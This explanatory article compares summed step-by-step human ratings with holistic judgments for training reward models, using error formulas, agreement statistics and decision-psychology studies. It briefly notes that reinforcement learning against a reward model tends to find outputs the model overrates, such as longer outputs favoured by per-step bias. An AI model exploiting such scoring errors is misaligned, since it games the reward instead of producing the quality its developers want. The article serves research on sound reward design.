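# Summed Step-Level Ratings and Holistic Judgments in Reward Modeling

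## How human judgments become a reward

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score for how good another AI system's output is, such as a chatbot's answer. Developers train reward models on human judgments because people can often recognise a good answer, but for most tasks nobody can write down a formula for one. Broadly, people either rate an output piece by piece, such as line by line, or give a single verdict on the whole. With piece-by-piece ratings, a formula combines them into one score. Human error affects the reward under both methods, but in different ways, and it is not obvious which method introduces less error.

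The most common kind of reward model learns from choices between two outputs. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. A person reads a prompt and two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each output a score, and the difference d (the score of A minus the score of B) becomes a prediction of the person's choice:

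probability that the person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If A scores one point above B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities or the penalties.

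In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this recipe to build InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but these overlap heavily, so the team had to process all the pairs from one prompt together to stop the reward model from overfitting.

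A finished reward model has two main uses. The simpler is best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N outputs for the same prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the generating model's weights unchanged, as *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, points out. The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs for thousands of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the model drifted far from its starting point, because hard training against a reward model tends to find outputs that the reward model overrates. A scoring error therefore does more harm in reinforcement learning, which steers the model towards overrated outputs, than in best-of-N selection, where it matters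 only if one of the N outputs is overrated.

### One wrong solution, four kinds of label

Take a small problem. Pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks 5 dollars. Maya buys four pens and two notebooks and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? The right answer is 28 dollars, and a language model produces this:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. Two notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10 dollars.
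3. Together they cost 12 + 10 = 22 dollars.
4. The change is 50 − 22 = 38 dollars.
5. So Maya gets 38 dollars.

The error is in step 4. Here is what each labelling scheme would record.

| Scheme | Who judges | What goes into the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level ratings | A person, line by line | right, right, right, wrong, and perhaps a label for step 5 |
| Overall score from 1 to 7 | A person, once | 3, say |
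| Choice between two solutions | A person, once | the other solution is better |
| Outcome label | A program with an answer key | incorrect |

Step 5 is awkward to label because it accurately copies the result of step 4, but that result is false. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, avoided this problem by using labels only up to the first wrong step. Their raters marked each line of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral reserved for ambiguous lines, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea.

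The overall score depends on what the rater cares about. A rater who values the method may give this solution a 4, because three lines are correct and the error is small, while one who only wants to know the change may give it a 1.

Whether a rater chooses a solution depends on what it is compared with. This solution loses to one that reaches 28, but it probably beats one that multiplies wrongly in step 1 and never corrects the error, even though both are wrong. Lambert likewise notes that in preference data generally, the chosen output only has to be better than the alternatives shown.

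A program can produce the outcome label without anyone reading the solution. It compares the final answer, 38, with the correct answer, 28, and records a failure. If another solution adds 12 and 10 to get 32, then subtracts 32 from 50 and gets 28, the two errors cancel and the program records a success, though a person who read those lines would not. An outcome label is therefore not a holistic human judgment, even though both attach one value to a whole output.

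Well-known comparisons blur the distinction between step-level ratings and holistic judgments. Lightman and colleagues compared a process reward model (PRM), trained on people's labels for each step, with an outcome reward model (ORM), trained on outcome labels. Most of those outcome labels came from automatic answer checks, which the researchers acknowledge misgrade solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. The experiment therefore compared human step labels with mostly automatic answer checks, and did not test how well people would have done by judging each solution as a whole.

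The terminology adds to the confusion. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional alignment as dominated by outcome reward models (ORMs), which judge only final answers. Lambert calls ORMs a niche and says most preference training uses models that learn from choices between whole outputs. Lambert's account fits chatbots better, since many of their tasks have no answer key. Nearly half of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model asked for free generation, such as a story.

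### Three choices that usually change together

Moving from whole-output to step-level judging normally changes three things at once: the size of the piece the rater judges, who combines the pieces, and the formula for combining them.

The size of the pieces a rater judges and the way those judgments are combined can vary independently. A rater could label all five steps of Maya's problem and then, with the labels in view, choose an overall score. The pieces are small, but the rater still combines them. A rater could also judge larger pieces, such as the arithmetic as a whole and the clarity as a whole, and a formula could add the two scores.

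The same ratings can give very different scores depending on the formula. If a right step is rated 1 and a wrong step 0, and step 5 counts as wrong, the ratings are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Their sum is 3 and their mean is 0.6, which make the solution look mostly good, but their product and minimum are both 0, which make it look worthless. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the trained PRM's estimates of the probability that each step was correct. A project could instead add up the raters' own labels and train a reward model on the totals. Any of these choices could explain why step-level judging does better or worse in an experiment.

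Researchers use "fine-grained" for two different things. Lambert uses it for feedback on small parts of an output, down to the single token (a word or fragment of a word). Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use it for a scale with more levels. Their raters still compare two whole responses, but can answer "slightly better" or "same" where the usual scheme allows only "better" or "worse". They found that reward models trained on a five-level scale predicted preferences more accurately than models trained on two levels. Many projects discard these finer distinctions. Lambert describes early work that collected choices on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to A or B for training. The five-level result is a good reason to keep the distinctions, but it is not evidence for rating smaller parts of a response.

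### Noise, bias, reliability and validity

A rating can miss the true quality of an output for two reasons, which it helps to write separately:

rating = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is error that varies between raters, or between occasions for the same rater, while bias is error in the same direction across raters. Suppose noise typically shifts a rating on a 1-7 scale by 1.2 points, and every rater also adds half a point to long answers. Averaging nine independent raters reduces the typical noise to 0.4 points, because noise is divided by the square root of the number of raters. The half-point bias remains however many raters are averaged.

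Liu and colleagues illustrate how averaging can cancel individual errors with a contest that Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but their average was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Averaging worked because the errors had no common direction. Liu and colleagues similarly assume in their mathematics that raters' labels equal, on average, the preference of the whole population. If everybody favors long answers, that bias is not an error when the target is the population's preference, but it is when the target is quality. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and flattery among the biases that preference data can pass on to a model.

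Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between outputs rather than noise. If the scores have a variance of 3 and noise accounts for 1, reliability is about 0.67. Validity is how well a score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes reliability as whether a measurement can be repeated and validity as whether it is correct. Raters who all reward length would give highly reliable scores, because length is a real difference between outputs, but the scores could still be poor measures of quality.

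Raters may agree more when they label longer pieces of text, but longer pieces can hide repetition. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers about their labelling projects, including one who had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotyping. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other, so it was hard to tell whether an exchange counted as one remark or three. The researcher's team moved to longer stretches of text because it expected raters to agree more. But a stereotype that came up three times in a stretch was then counted only once, and the researcher thought repetition was part of what made such remarks matter.

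Adding raters cannot fix a validity problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that each person has a preference about the response, that the rating task captures it, and that combining raters who disagree recovers the true signal. Averaging cannot recover a preference that the rater never had. Testing the trained model on the same people does not solve the problem either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, warned that success with one's own labelers shows that the model fits their ratings well, but not whether those ratings capture what matters.

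### Measuring agreement

True quality is usually unknown, so projects use inter-rater agreement instead, meaning how closely different people rate the same thing. Many projects do not report it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of the papers gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

The raw percentage of matching labels can mislead, because two raters who guessed would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

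kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) tabulates an example in which two examiners judged whether each of 60 dogs had a left eye sound enough for breeding.

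| | Examiner 2: yes | Examiner 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: yes | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The examiners agreed on 53 eyes out of 60, or 88.3%. Examiner 1 said yes to 58 eyes and examiner 2 to 53. Two people answering at random with those rates of yes would both say yes 85.4% of the time and both say no 0.4% of the time, so chance agreement is 85.8%. Kappa is (88.3 − 85.8) / (100 − 85.8), which is 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then rearranged the numbers so that the examiners agreed on 27 yeses and 26 noes, with the same seven disagreements. Raw agreement was still 88.3%, but chance agreement fell to about 50% and kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa can also drop below zero while raw agreement stays high, as in one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

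At least one examiner answered "no" for eight eyes, but both did so for only one. The examiners barely agreed on which eyes were bad, and the many easy yeses hid this disagreement. Step labels can easily be just as uneven, since a solution may contain many sound lines and one mistake, and a reward model learns what a mistake looks like from the rare "wrong" labels. Kappa, however, falls when one label becomes rare, even if the raters are no more careless than before, so Kowalska and colleagues advise caution in comparing kappas across studies with different mixes of labels.

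Raw agreement percentages are even harder to compare across tasks. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which they call quite high. In a choice between two outputs, if either is equally likely to win and there are no ties, chance agreement is 50%, so 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The dog examiners' kappa was only 0.18, even though their raw agreement was almost 16 points higher. Step labels with 88% agreement could therefore be less reliable than whole-output choices with 73% agreement.

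### The comparison that matters

A fair comparison of step-level and holistic ratings also has to hold human time fixed. In the time one rater takes to label every line of a long solution, other raters might give several overall verdicts, and averaging those would remove some noise. How much this matters depends on the task. Lightman and colleagues argue that, without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake, so labeling the steps up to that point takes people about as much effort as one careful verdict. An essay or a piece of advice may have no first mistake to find, in which case this argument doesn't apply.

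More accurate scores may not train a better model. Step labels show where the error is, which could help a reward model learn even if the combined score were no more accurate than an overall verdict. A score that is accurate on average could also contain a few large errors for reinforcement learning to exploit. Researchers therefore need to find out both which method gives scores closer to the quality people care about, for the same amount of human time, and which one trains the better model.

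## How rater error adds up in a summed score

Suppose a rater scores every step of an output and a program adds up the scores. Each score is slightly wrong, and all of those errors end up in the total. The total can be more accurate than an overall verdict if some scores are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel, but it can be much less accurate if the scores all err in the same direction, because the errors accumulate.

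### The error of a sum

Take an output with n steps. Let v_i be the true value of step i, and assume for now that the true value of the whole output is v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n. A rater's score for step i is

score for step i = v_i + b + h + e_i

The last three terms are errors.

- b is the bias that all raters share. It is the same on every step. If people generally score steps half a point too high, b is 0.5.
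- h is the rater's halo for this output, a general impression that leaks into every step's score (an effect familiar from psychological experiments). It is the same on all n steps, but it differs between raters and between outputs. It averages zero and has variance t².
- e_i is independent error, such as a misread line. It takes a new value on every step, averages zero and has variance s².

The variance of an error that averages zero is the average of its square, so t and s are the typical sizes, in points, of the halo and the independent error.

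Adding the n scores and subtracting the true total leaves

error of the sum = nb + nh + (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n)

The mean squared error is the average of the square of this. The bias contributes n²b² and the halo n²t². Squaring the bracket gives n squares, which average s² each, and a lot of cross products such as e_1 × e_2. The cross products average zero because an error on one step is unrelated to the error on any other, so the bracket contributes only ns². If k raters each score every step and the project averages their totals, the random part shrinks by a factor of k:

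mean squared error of the sum = n²b² + (n²t² + ns²) / k

A holistic score has a single bias, B, and a single random error with variance w²:

mean squared error of the holistic score = B² + w² / k

Doubling the number of steps doubles the contribution of independent error to the sum, but quadruples the contributions of halo and bias. The holistic error w probably grows with length too. Cho's (1992) dissertation on how consistently people rate job offers, *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, cites earlier work in which overall judgments became noisier as people tried to consider more things at once. The formula for the holistic score doesn't show this growth, because w has to be measured separately for each kind of output.

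### When each score is more accurate

Without bias, the sum is more accurate whenever n²t² + ns² is smaller than w². The number of raters doesn't affect that comparison, because averaging shrinks both errors by the same factor, but it matters a great deal when there is bias. The table is for an output of ten steps, with s = 1 and w = 4.

| Case | Squared error of the sum | Squared error of the holistic score |
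|---|---|---|
| One rater, no halo, no bias | 10 | 16 |
| One rater, halo of t = 0.5, no bias | 35 | 16 |
| 25 raters, no halo, b = 0.5 and B = 2 | 25.4 | 4.64 |

In the top row, ten independent errors of about one point each typically put the total off by 3.2 points (the square root of 10), while the overall verdict is typically off by 4. The best argument for summing is that a rater can be quite careless on every step and still produce a decent total.

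The halo in the middle row adds 10² × 0.5² = 25 to the squared error of the total, more than tripling it. The halo would be hard to spot in the ratings, since it is half the size of the independent error on each step and makes a rater's errors on any two steps correlate at only 0.2. With these values of s and w, the sum loses its advantage once the typical halo passes about 0.24 points.

In the bottom row, 25 raters cut the sum's noise from 10 to 0.4, but the bias still contributes 10² × 0.5² = 25. The holistic score has a bias of 4 and noise of 0.64. Adding another thousand raters would reduce the sum's total error only to just above 25.

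Averaging over more raters reduces noise but not bias, so the better method can depend on the number of raters per output. Suppose b is 0.25 instead of 0.5, with everything else in the bottom row unchanged. With one rater, the squared error is 16.25 for the sum and 20 for the holistic score. With two raters, it is 11.25 for the sum and 12 for the holistic score. With three, it is 9.58 for the sum and 9.33 for the holistic score, and the holistic score's error remains lower as more raters are added. A pilot study with one rater per output would therefore favor the sum, which is the worse choice if the full project uses three or more.

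With enough raters, only the biases matter, so the summed score has the larger error if n times b is larger than B. Whether it is larger can't be derived from the mathematics alone. If b were 0.1 in the example with 25 raters, the sum's squared error would be 1.4 and the holistic score's would still be 4.64. If people form an overall verdict by adding up the steps in their heads, with the same generosity on each, then B equals n times b and neither method has an advantage on bias. Averaging dilutes the halo effect when a polished layout impresses one rater, but if it impresses every rater, the extra credit becomes part of the bias b and averaging doesn't remove it.

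### Longer outputs collect more bias

Reward models mostly learn from differences between outputs, and best-of-N selection uses only their ranking, so a bias that is the same for both outputs being compared would do no harm. In a summed score, a constant bias per step adds the same amount to both outputs only if they have the same number of steps.

Suppose one output has 12 steps, another has 8, and raters score every step 0.2 points too high. The error adds 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 points to the longer output's total and 1.6 to the shorter one's, which gives the longer output a 0.8-point advantage. If these totals were used as scores in the Bradley–Terry model, the model would predict a 69% chance that the longer of two equally good outputs is preferred. If raters are too harsh instead, with b at −0.2, the shorter output has the 0.8-point advantage.

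The rating scale can reward extra lines even when raters make no mistakes. If a right step earns 1 and a wrong step 0, splitting one correct line of Maya's shopping problem into two correct lines earns an extra point for the same reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 7, even a useless line adds at least a point. A scale that gives zero to a line that contributes nothing avoids the problem in principle, but raters have to use the zero accurately, because any undeserved credit for filler is added again with each line.

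The same thing happens when the parts are criteria instead of steps. If a rubric has three items about clarity and one about accuracy, and the formula adds them up, clarity counts three times as much. Asking people to set the weights doesn't reliably correct this. Cho describes an experiment by Weber in which people weighted the attributes of cars. Some saw a single attribute, cost per mile, and others saw it split into depreciation per mile and yearly operating costs. People gave the two parts together significantly more weight than the undivided attribute. In a later experiment by Weber and colleagues, with objectives divided into three, four or six attributes, people again overweighted whatever was spelled out in detail.

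Dividing the total by the number of steps removes the advantage outputs get from having more steps, but the score then rewards a high average rating instead of a high total. Holistic judgments can also favour longer outputs, though the size of that bonus depends on the rater's taste rather than on how the output is divided into steps.

In a single comparison, the longer output's head start of 0.8 points is small next to the noise. The two totals contain 20 independent step errors with a combined variance of 20, so the difference between the totals is typically off by 4.5 points. But the noise favours the longer output in some pairs and the shorter one in others, so it largely averages out over thousands of training pairs. The head start remains because it always favours the longer output.

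### Giving both methods the same amount of time

The formulas so far give both methods the same number of raters, which is unfair to whichever method is quicker. Let m be the minutes a person needs to rate one step, and M the minutes needed for a verdict on the whole output. A budget of T minutes per output then buys T/(nm) complete sets of step ratings or T/M overall verdicts. Putting these in place of k, and leaving bias aside, the sum has the smaller error when

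nm / M < w² / (n²t² + ns²)

The budget T cancels, so the left side is how many times longer step-by-step rating takes than one overall verdict, and the right side is how many times larger the overall verdict's squared error is.

In the example without halo, the right side is 16/10 = 1.6, so rating the steps is worthwhile if it takes up to 1.6 times as long as an overall verdict. Suppose a step takes one minute and an overall verdict takes four. Forty minutes is then enough for four sets of step ratings, whose average has a squared error of 10/4 = 2.5, or ten overall verdicts, whose average has a squared error of 16/10 = 1.6. The holistic method is better in this case, although a single holistic verdict is worse than a single sum. If a careful verdict takes ten minutes, forty minutes is enough for only four, whose average has a squared error of 16/4 = 4, so the sum is better.

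Lightman and colleagues argue that judging a mathematical solution without an answer key means searching for its first mistake. If so, the time ratio is close to 1, and the sum would have the advantage in the example without halo. With a halo of 0.5, the right side falls to 16/35, or 0.46, so the sum would have the advantage only if step-by-step rating took less than half as long as an overall verdict. That is hard to imagine, because the step rater also has to read the whole output. Extra time doesn't reduce bias under either method.

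Another way to use the time is to have a different person rate each step. Ten steps then carry ten people's halos, which partly cancel as independent errors do. The squared error without bias becomes n(t² + s²), which is 12.5 in the example, compared with 35 for the same number of step ratings from one person. The sum is again more accurate than the single overall verdict.

*Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of dividing up the scoring of job and university applicants. In both, people scored each attribute separately and a formula combined the scores. An evaluator scored either every attribute of a few applicants or one or a few attributes of many applicants. In models, simulations and crowdsourcing experiments, seeing more applicants helped evaluators apply a consistent standard. Evaluators who saw whole applications worked more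 efficiently, partly because they could stop early when one attribute ruled an applicant out. The results on discrimination were mixed.

Splitting the work among several people only makes sense if they can judge the parts separately. Wang and colleagues point out that reviews of scientific papers often can't be split this way, since a reviewer has to read the entire paper. Steps in a solution are also hard to split, because nobody can check line 9 without knowing lines 1 to 8. Ten people would each have to read most of the solution, and the time per step would rise sharply. Separate criteria, such as grammar and factual accuracy, are probably easier to assign to different people.

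### When the two scores have different units

Comparing squared errors only makes sense if both scores use the same unit, and they rarely do. Ten right-or-wrong labels add up to a number from 0 to 10, while an overall score may run from 1 to 7. Reliability avoids the problem because it compares noise with the real differences on the same scale. For outputs of equal length,

reliability of the sum = V / (V + (n²t² + ns²)/k)

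reliability of the holistic score = U / (U + w²/k)

Here V is the variance of the true totals across outputs, and U is the variance of true overall quality on the holistic scale.

Suppose the true value of each step has a variance of 1 across outputs, and the true values of any two steps correlate at 0.2, because a model that gets one step right is more likely to get the others right. Ten steps then give V = 10 + 90 × 0.2 = 28, where 90 is the number of ordered pairs of different steps. With one rater and no halo, the reliability of the sum is 28/38, or 0.74. A holistic score on a 1–7 scale with w = 1.2 and U = 2.16 has a squared error of only 1.44, compared with 10 for the sum, but it is worse at telling outputs apart because its reliability is 2.16/3.6 = 0.60. A halo of 0.5 lowers the reliability of the sum to 28/63, or 0.44, which is below that of the holistic score.

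Summing ratings makes a score more reliable only to the extent that the steps share some common quality, a limit that the squared errors don't show. If the true values of the steps were unrelated, V would be 10 and the reliability of the sum would be 10/20 = 0.5, the same as for a single step rating. If they were perfectly correlated, V would be 100 and the reliability would be 0.91. A halo makes the steps appear to share a quality even when they don't.

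Nobody knows V or U in practice, but a project can estimate reliability by having the same outputs scored twice. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) defines test reliability as the correlation between scores from two equivalent testings. For reward modeling, the two sets of scores should come from different people. If one person scores an output twice and has the same general impression both times, the halo error repeats and raises the correlation as if it were a real difference between outputs. Length bias has the same effect, even when different people do the scoring.

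### Earlier work on decomposed judgments

Decision researchers worked out much of this theory in the 1980s and 1990s, for people who were estimating probabilities or choosing between jobs. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, asked how much random error remains when a person estimates a probability in parts. The parts come from a standard rule:

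P(A) = P(A given B_1) × P(B_1) + … + P(A given B_n) × P(B_n)

A builder, for instance, could estimate the chance that a road opens late by estimating the chance of a wet spring, the chance of a delay if spring is wet, and the chance of a delay if it is dry. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer treated each estimate as a true score plus random error. They allowed errors in the conditional probabilities to correlate with one another, and errors in the probabilities of the background events to do the same, but they assumed for their main formula that the two kinds of error were unrelated.

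Their model gives results close to those for summed ratings. Suppose a wet spring has a true probability of 50%, and the true chance of a delay is 80% in a wet spring and 20% in a dry one. Each of the builder's estimates, including a direct guess at the chance of a delay, is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the errors in the two conditional estimates are independent, the combined estimate is typically off by 9.4 points, slightly better than the direct guess. If those errors correlate at 0.5, because a pessimistic builder overestimates the chance of a delay in both kinds of spring, the combined estimate is typically off by 10.6 points and the direct guess is better. Cho reports that Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer concluded that decomposition can reduce error considerably, especially when people can estimate the parts more precisely than the whole, but that adding parts helps only up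 to a point.

Ravinder and Kleinmuntz's *Random error in additive decompositions of multiattribute utility* (1991) extended the analysis to options scored by adding up ratings of several attributes, the closest match to a summed reward. Cho then calculated how quickly the benefit of adding attributes shrinks. With an equally weighted average, independent errors, and attribute ratings as noisy as an overall rating, using two attributes cuts the typical error by 29% compared with one overall rating. A third attribute cuts the remaining error by 18%, and a fourth cuts what is left by 13%. If the rater also chooses the weights, errors in the weights affect the score too, and the typical error with two attributes could be anywhere from 29% smaller to 22% larger than that of a holistic rating.

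Cho's calculation has no halo term. It also defines the true value of an attribute as the average of what the same person would say on many occasions. A rater who always overvalues long answers makes no error by that definition. The theory predicts how consistently each person will rate, but training a reward model requires scores that match the quality of the output.

Later experiments also mostly measured self-agreement. Ravinder (1992), in *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, had people evaluate options twice under both methods. One group saw options with three attributes and the other saw options with five. In both groups, the summed scores had significantly less random error than the holistic ones, as the theory predicted, but five attributes were not significantly better than three. The extra attributes should have helped if the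 errors were independent, so errors shared across attributes may have cancelled the gain. Noisy weights could have had the same effect.

Cho had people rate six hypothetical jobs twice, two weeks apart, using anything from a single overall score to twelve specific attributes. The more attributes people used, the less their scores changed between sessions. But the correlations between sessions, which reflect whether the jobs kept their relative positions, did not differ significantly with the number of attributes. This is probably because averages of many attributes bunch together, so both the noise and the real differences between jobs shrink. Correlations based on six jobs are also imprecise, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

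Morera and Budescu (1998), in *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making*, used two established methods to test the principle that people should split a hard decision into parts and combine the parts by a rule. In SMARTS, people rate each option on each attribute and weight the attributes by how much the gap between the worst and best option matters. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), people compare things two at a time, and a calculation turns the comparisons into weights and scores. Morera and Budescu checked how closely the decomposed and holistic judgments agreed and how stable each was over time. When they measured the stability of rank orders, the AHP results contradicted the principle. When they used a linear measure of stability, the SMARTS trend as decisions grew more complex also contradicted the prediction.

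Morera and Budescu later reported a result in favour of the principle in *Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies* (2001). The theory that Ravinder and Kleinmuntz had developed for summed scores also fitted the AHP, and decomposed judgments were more consistent than holistic ones. Their unfavourable AHP result from 1998 may differ because it concerned rank order, whereas the 2001 experiment measured the variance of random error. Cho's experiment shows a similar split, with steadier scores but no clear improvement in relative position, the criterion that matters most for reward models. *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (Morera, 1997), which also compared the judgments with an objective standard, concluded that the success of divide and conquer depends on the criterion chosen.

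Some studies checked accuracy against known answers. In two experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, and their decomposed probability estimates were more reliable and more accurate than their direct ones. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor found that multiplying separate estimates improved accuracy only for quantities that were extreme and uncertain. In these tasks, unlike many in reward modeling, the rule for combining the parts is correct by definition. For example, the probability of a late road is the weighted sum of its parts, but the quality of an essay is not necessarily the sum of the quality of its paragraphs.

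### Value that lies between the steps

Everything so far assumed that the true value of an output is the sum of the values of its steps. Often it is not, and the difference needs a term of its own:

true value of the output = v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n + g

Here g is the value, positive or negative, that comes from how the steps fit together. Suppose a chatbot advises someone with flu to take paracetamol for the fever, and two lines later suggests a cold remedy to help with sleep. Each suggestion is reasonable on its own, but many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so someone who follows both could take too much. The value of g is then large and negative, though it appears in neither step.

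A summed score leaves g out, so its squared error becomes (nb − g)² plus the noise. Even if the raters have no bias, halo or independent error, the squared error is still g². If g is −5, that is 25, worse than the 16 of the single noisy holistic rater in the earlier example, provided that this rater notices how the two suggestions interact. Cho reports that Mosleh and Bier distinguish parameter errors from modelling errors. Parameter errors are errors in judging the parts, and better or more numerous ratings can reduce them. More ratings do not reduce modelling errors, which include leaving out an important part, ignoring how parts depend on each other and choosing the wrong formula.

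A simple weighted sum can still come very close to people's true preferences when the attributes interact, as it did in several studies Cho cites. Cho also describes Dawes and Corrigan's explanation that such sums work well when more of each attribute is always better, or always worse, whatever the other attributes are. Pay and location in a job offer meet this condition, since higher pay is welcome in any city. The cold remedy doesn't, because it helps on its own but does harm when taken with paracetamol.

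Step raters can recover part of g if they see the earlier steps. A rater who has just read the advice on paracetamol can mark the cold remedy as a mistake, so the total reflects the harm. Seeing earlier steps doesn't help with omissions. An answer can make ten accurate statements but never warn the reader to see a doctor if the fever lasts, and a proof can have only valid lines but establish half of the claim. Step raters have nothing to mark down in these cases because no line is wrong. A project can add a question to the form about whether anything important is missing, but the rater has to judge the output as a whole to answer it.

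## Errors people make when judging a whole at once

A person who gives one verdict on a long answer has to notice its parts, remember them, decide how much each matters and combine them. Psychologists have found errors at each stage. Most of their experiments used pain, consumer goods or test scores, and not all the errors carry over to AI output.

### Remembering the parts

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial repeated those 60 seconds and added 30 more, during which the water warmed by about one degree but most students still found it unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32, 22 chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and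 more. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted (duration neglect). The rule also fits the students who chose differently. During the trials, the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it. Discomfort barely fell for the other 11, of whom 6 chose the short trial and 5 chose the long one.

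An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman gave people lists of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly made every five minutes. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. Three ways of scoring the two lists give these results:

| | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |
| Mean of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 |

The longer episode is worse only when judged by its sum. The peak-end rule and the plain mean both make it better, so this pair of lists can't show which of those two rules people use.

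The people in that study had the ratings in writing. Liersch and McKenzie (2009) point out that memory therefore played no part, and that the usual explanation was that people focused on the peak and the end. In their own experiments, showing the ratings as graphs eliminated the neglect. A rater scoring a chatbot's answer can also scroll back up, but this helps little if the rater focuses on the worst line and the last line.

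Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up stones in the body. The patients rated their pain every minute and judged the total an hour after the procedure. According to Shadmehr (2013), the judgments of total pain correlated at 0.6 with peak pain, at 0.4 with pain at the end and at about 0.67 with the two combined. The colonoscopies took from 4 to 67 minutes, but duration did not predict the judgments. Peak and end pain together explained less than half of the variation in remembered pain.

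*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients that tested whether changing the end of a procedure changes how patients rate the whole procedure. For about half of them, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in place for up to three minutes before taking it out. These patients had less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Across all the patients, average pain predicted the later rating better (a correlation of 0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or pain at the end (0.33) did.

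The neglect of duration has held up better than the special role of peaks and ends. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes. The peak and end correlated at 0.58 with overall evaluations, about as strongly as the plain average did, while duration had essentially no effect. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict people's overall ratings, but the moment-by-moment total did not. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, review studies in which the average predicted best, mostly studies of milder experiences such as ordinary days and holidays. Reading a chatbot's answer is also a mild experience, so people's overall rating of an answer is probably close to an average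 of its parts, with extra weight on the worst and last ones.

### Averaging instead of adding

A person who averages the quality of an answer's points will rate the answer lower for including a good point that is weaker than the rest. If an answer makes two points worth 9 each, adding a third worth 5 raises the sum from 18 to 23 but lowers the mean from 9 to 7.7.

Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, found that people judged a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set can't be worth less, since its owner could throw the broken pieces away.

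*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) showed in seven studies that people who put an offer together tend to add up the value of its parts, while people who evaluate it tend to average them. In the first study, presenters spent extra money to make a product bundle look more expensive, but evaluators thought the result was worth less. *Top 10 reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) found the same pattern in written arguments, which are closer to chatbot answers. Public agencies and non-profits had added mildly strong reasons to their lists of reasons to quit smoking, vote or exercise. Readers found these lists less persuasive than shorter ones with only the strong reasons.

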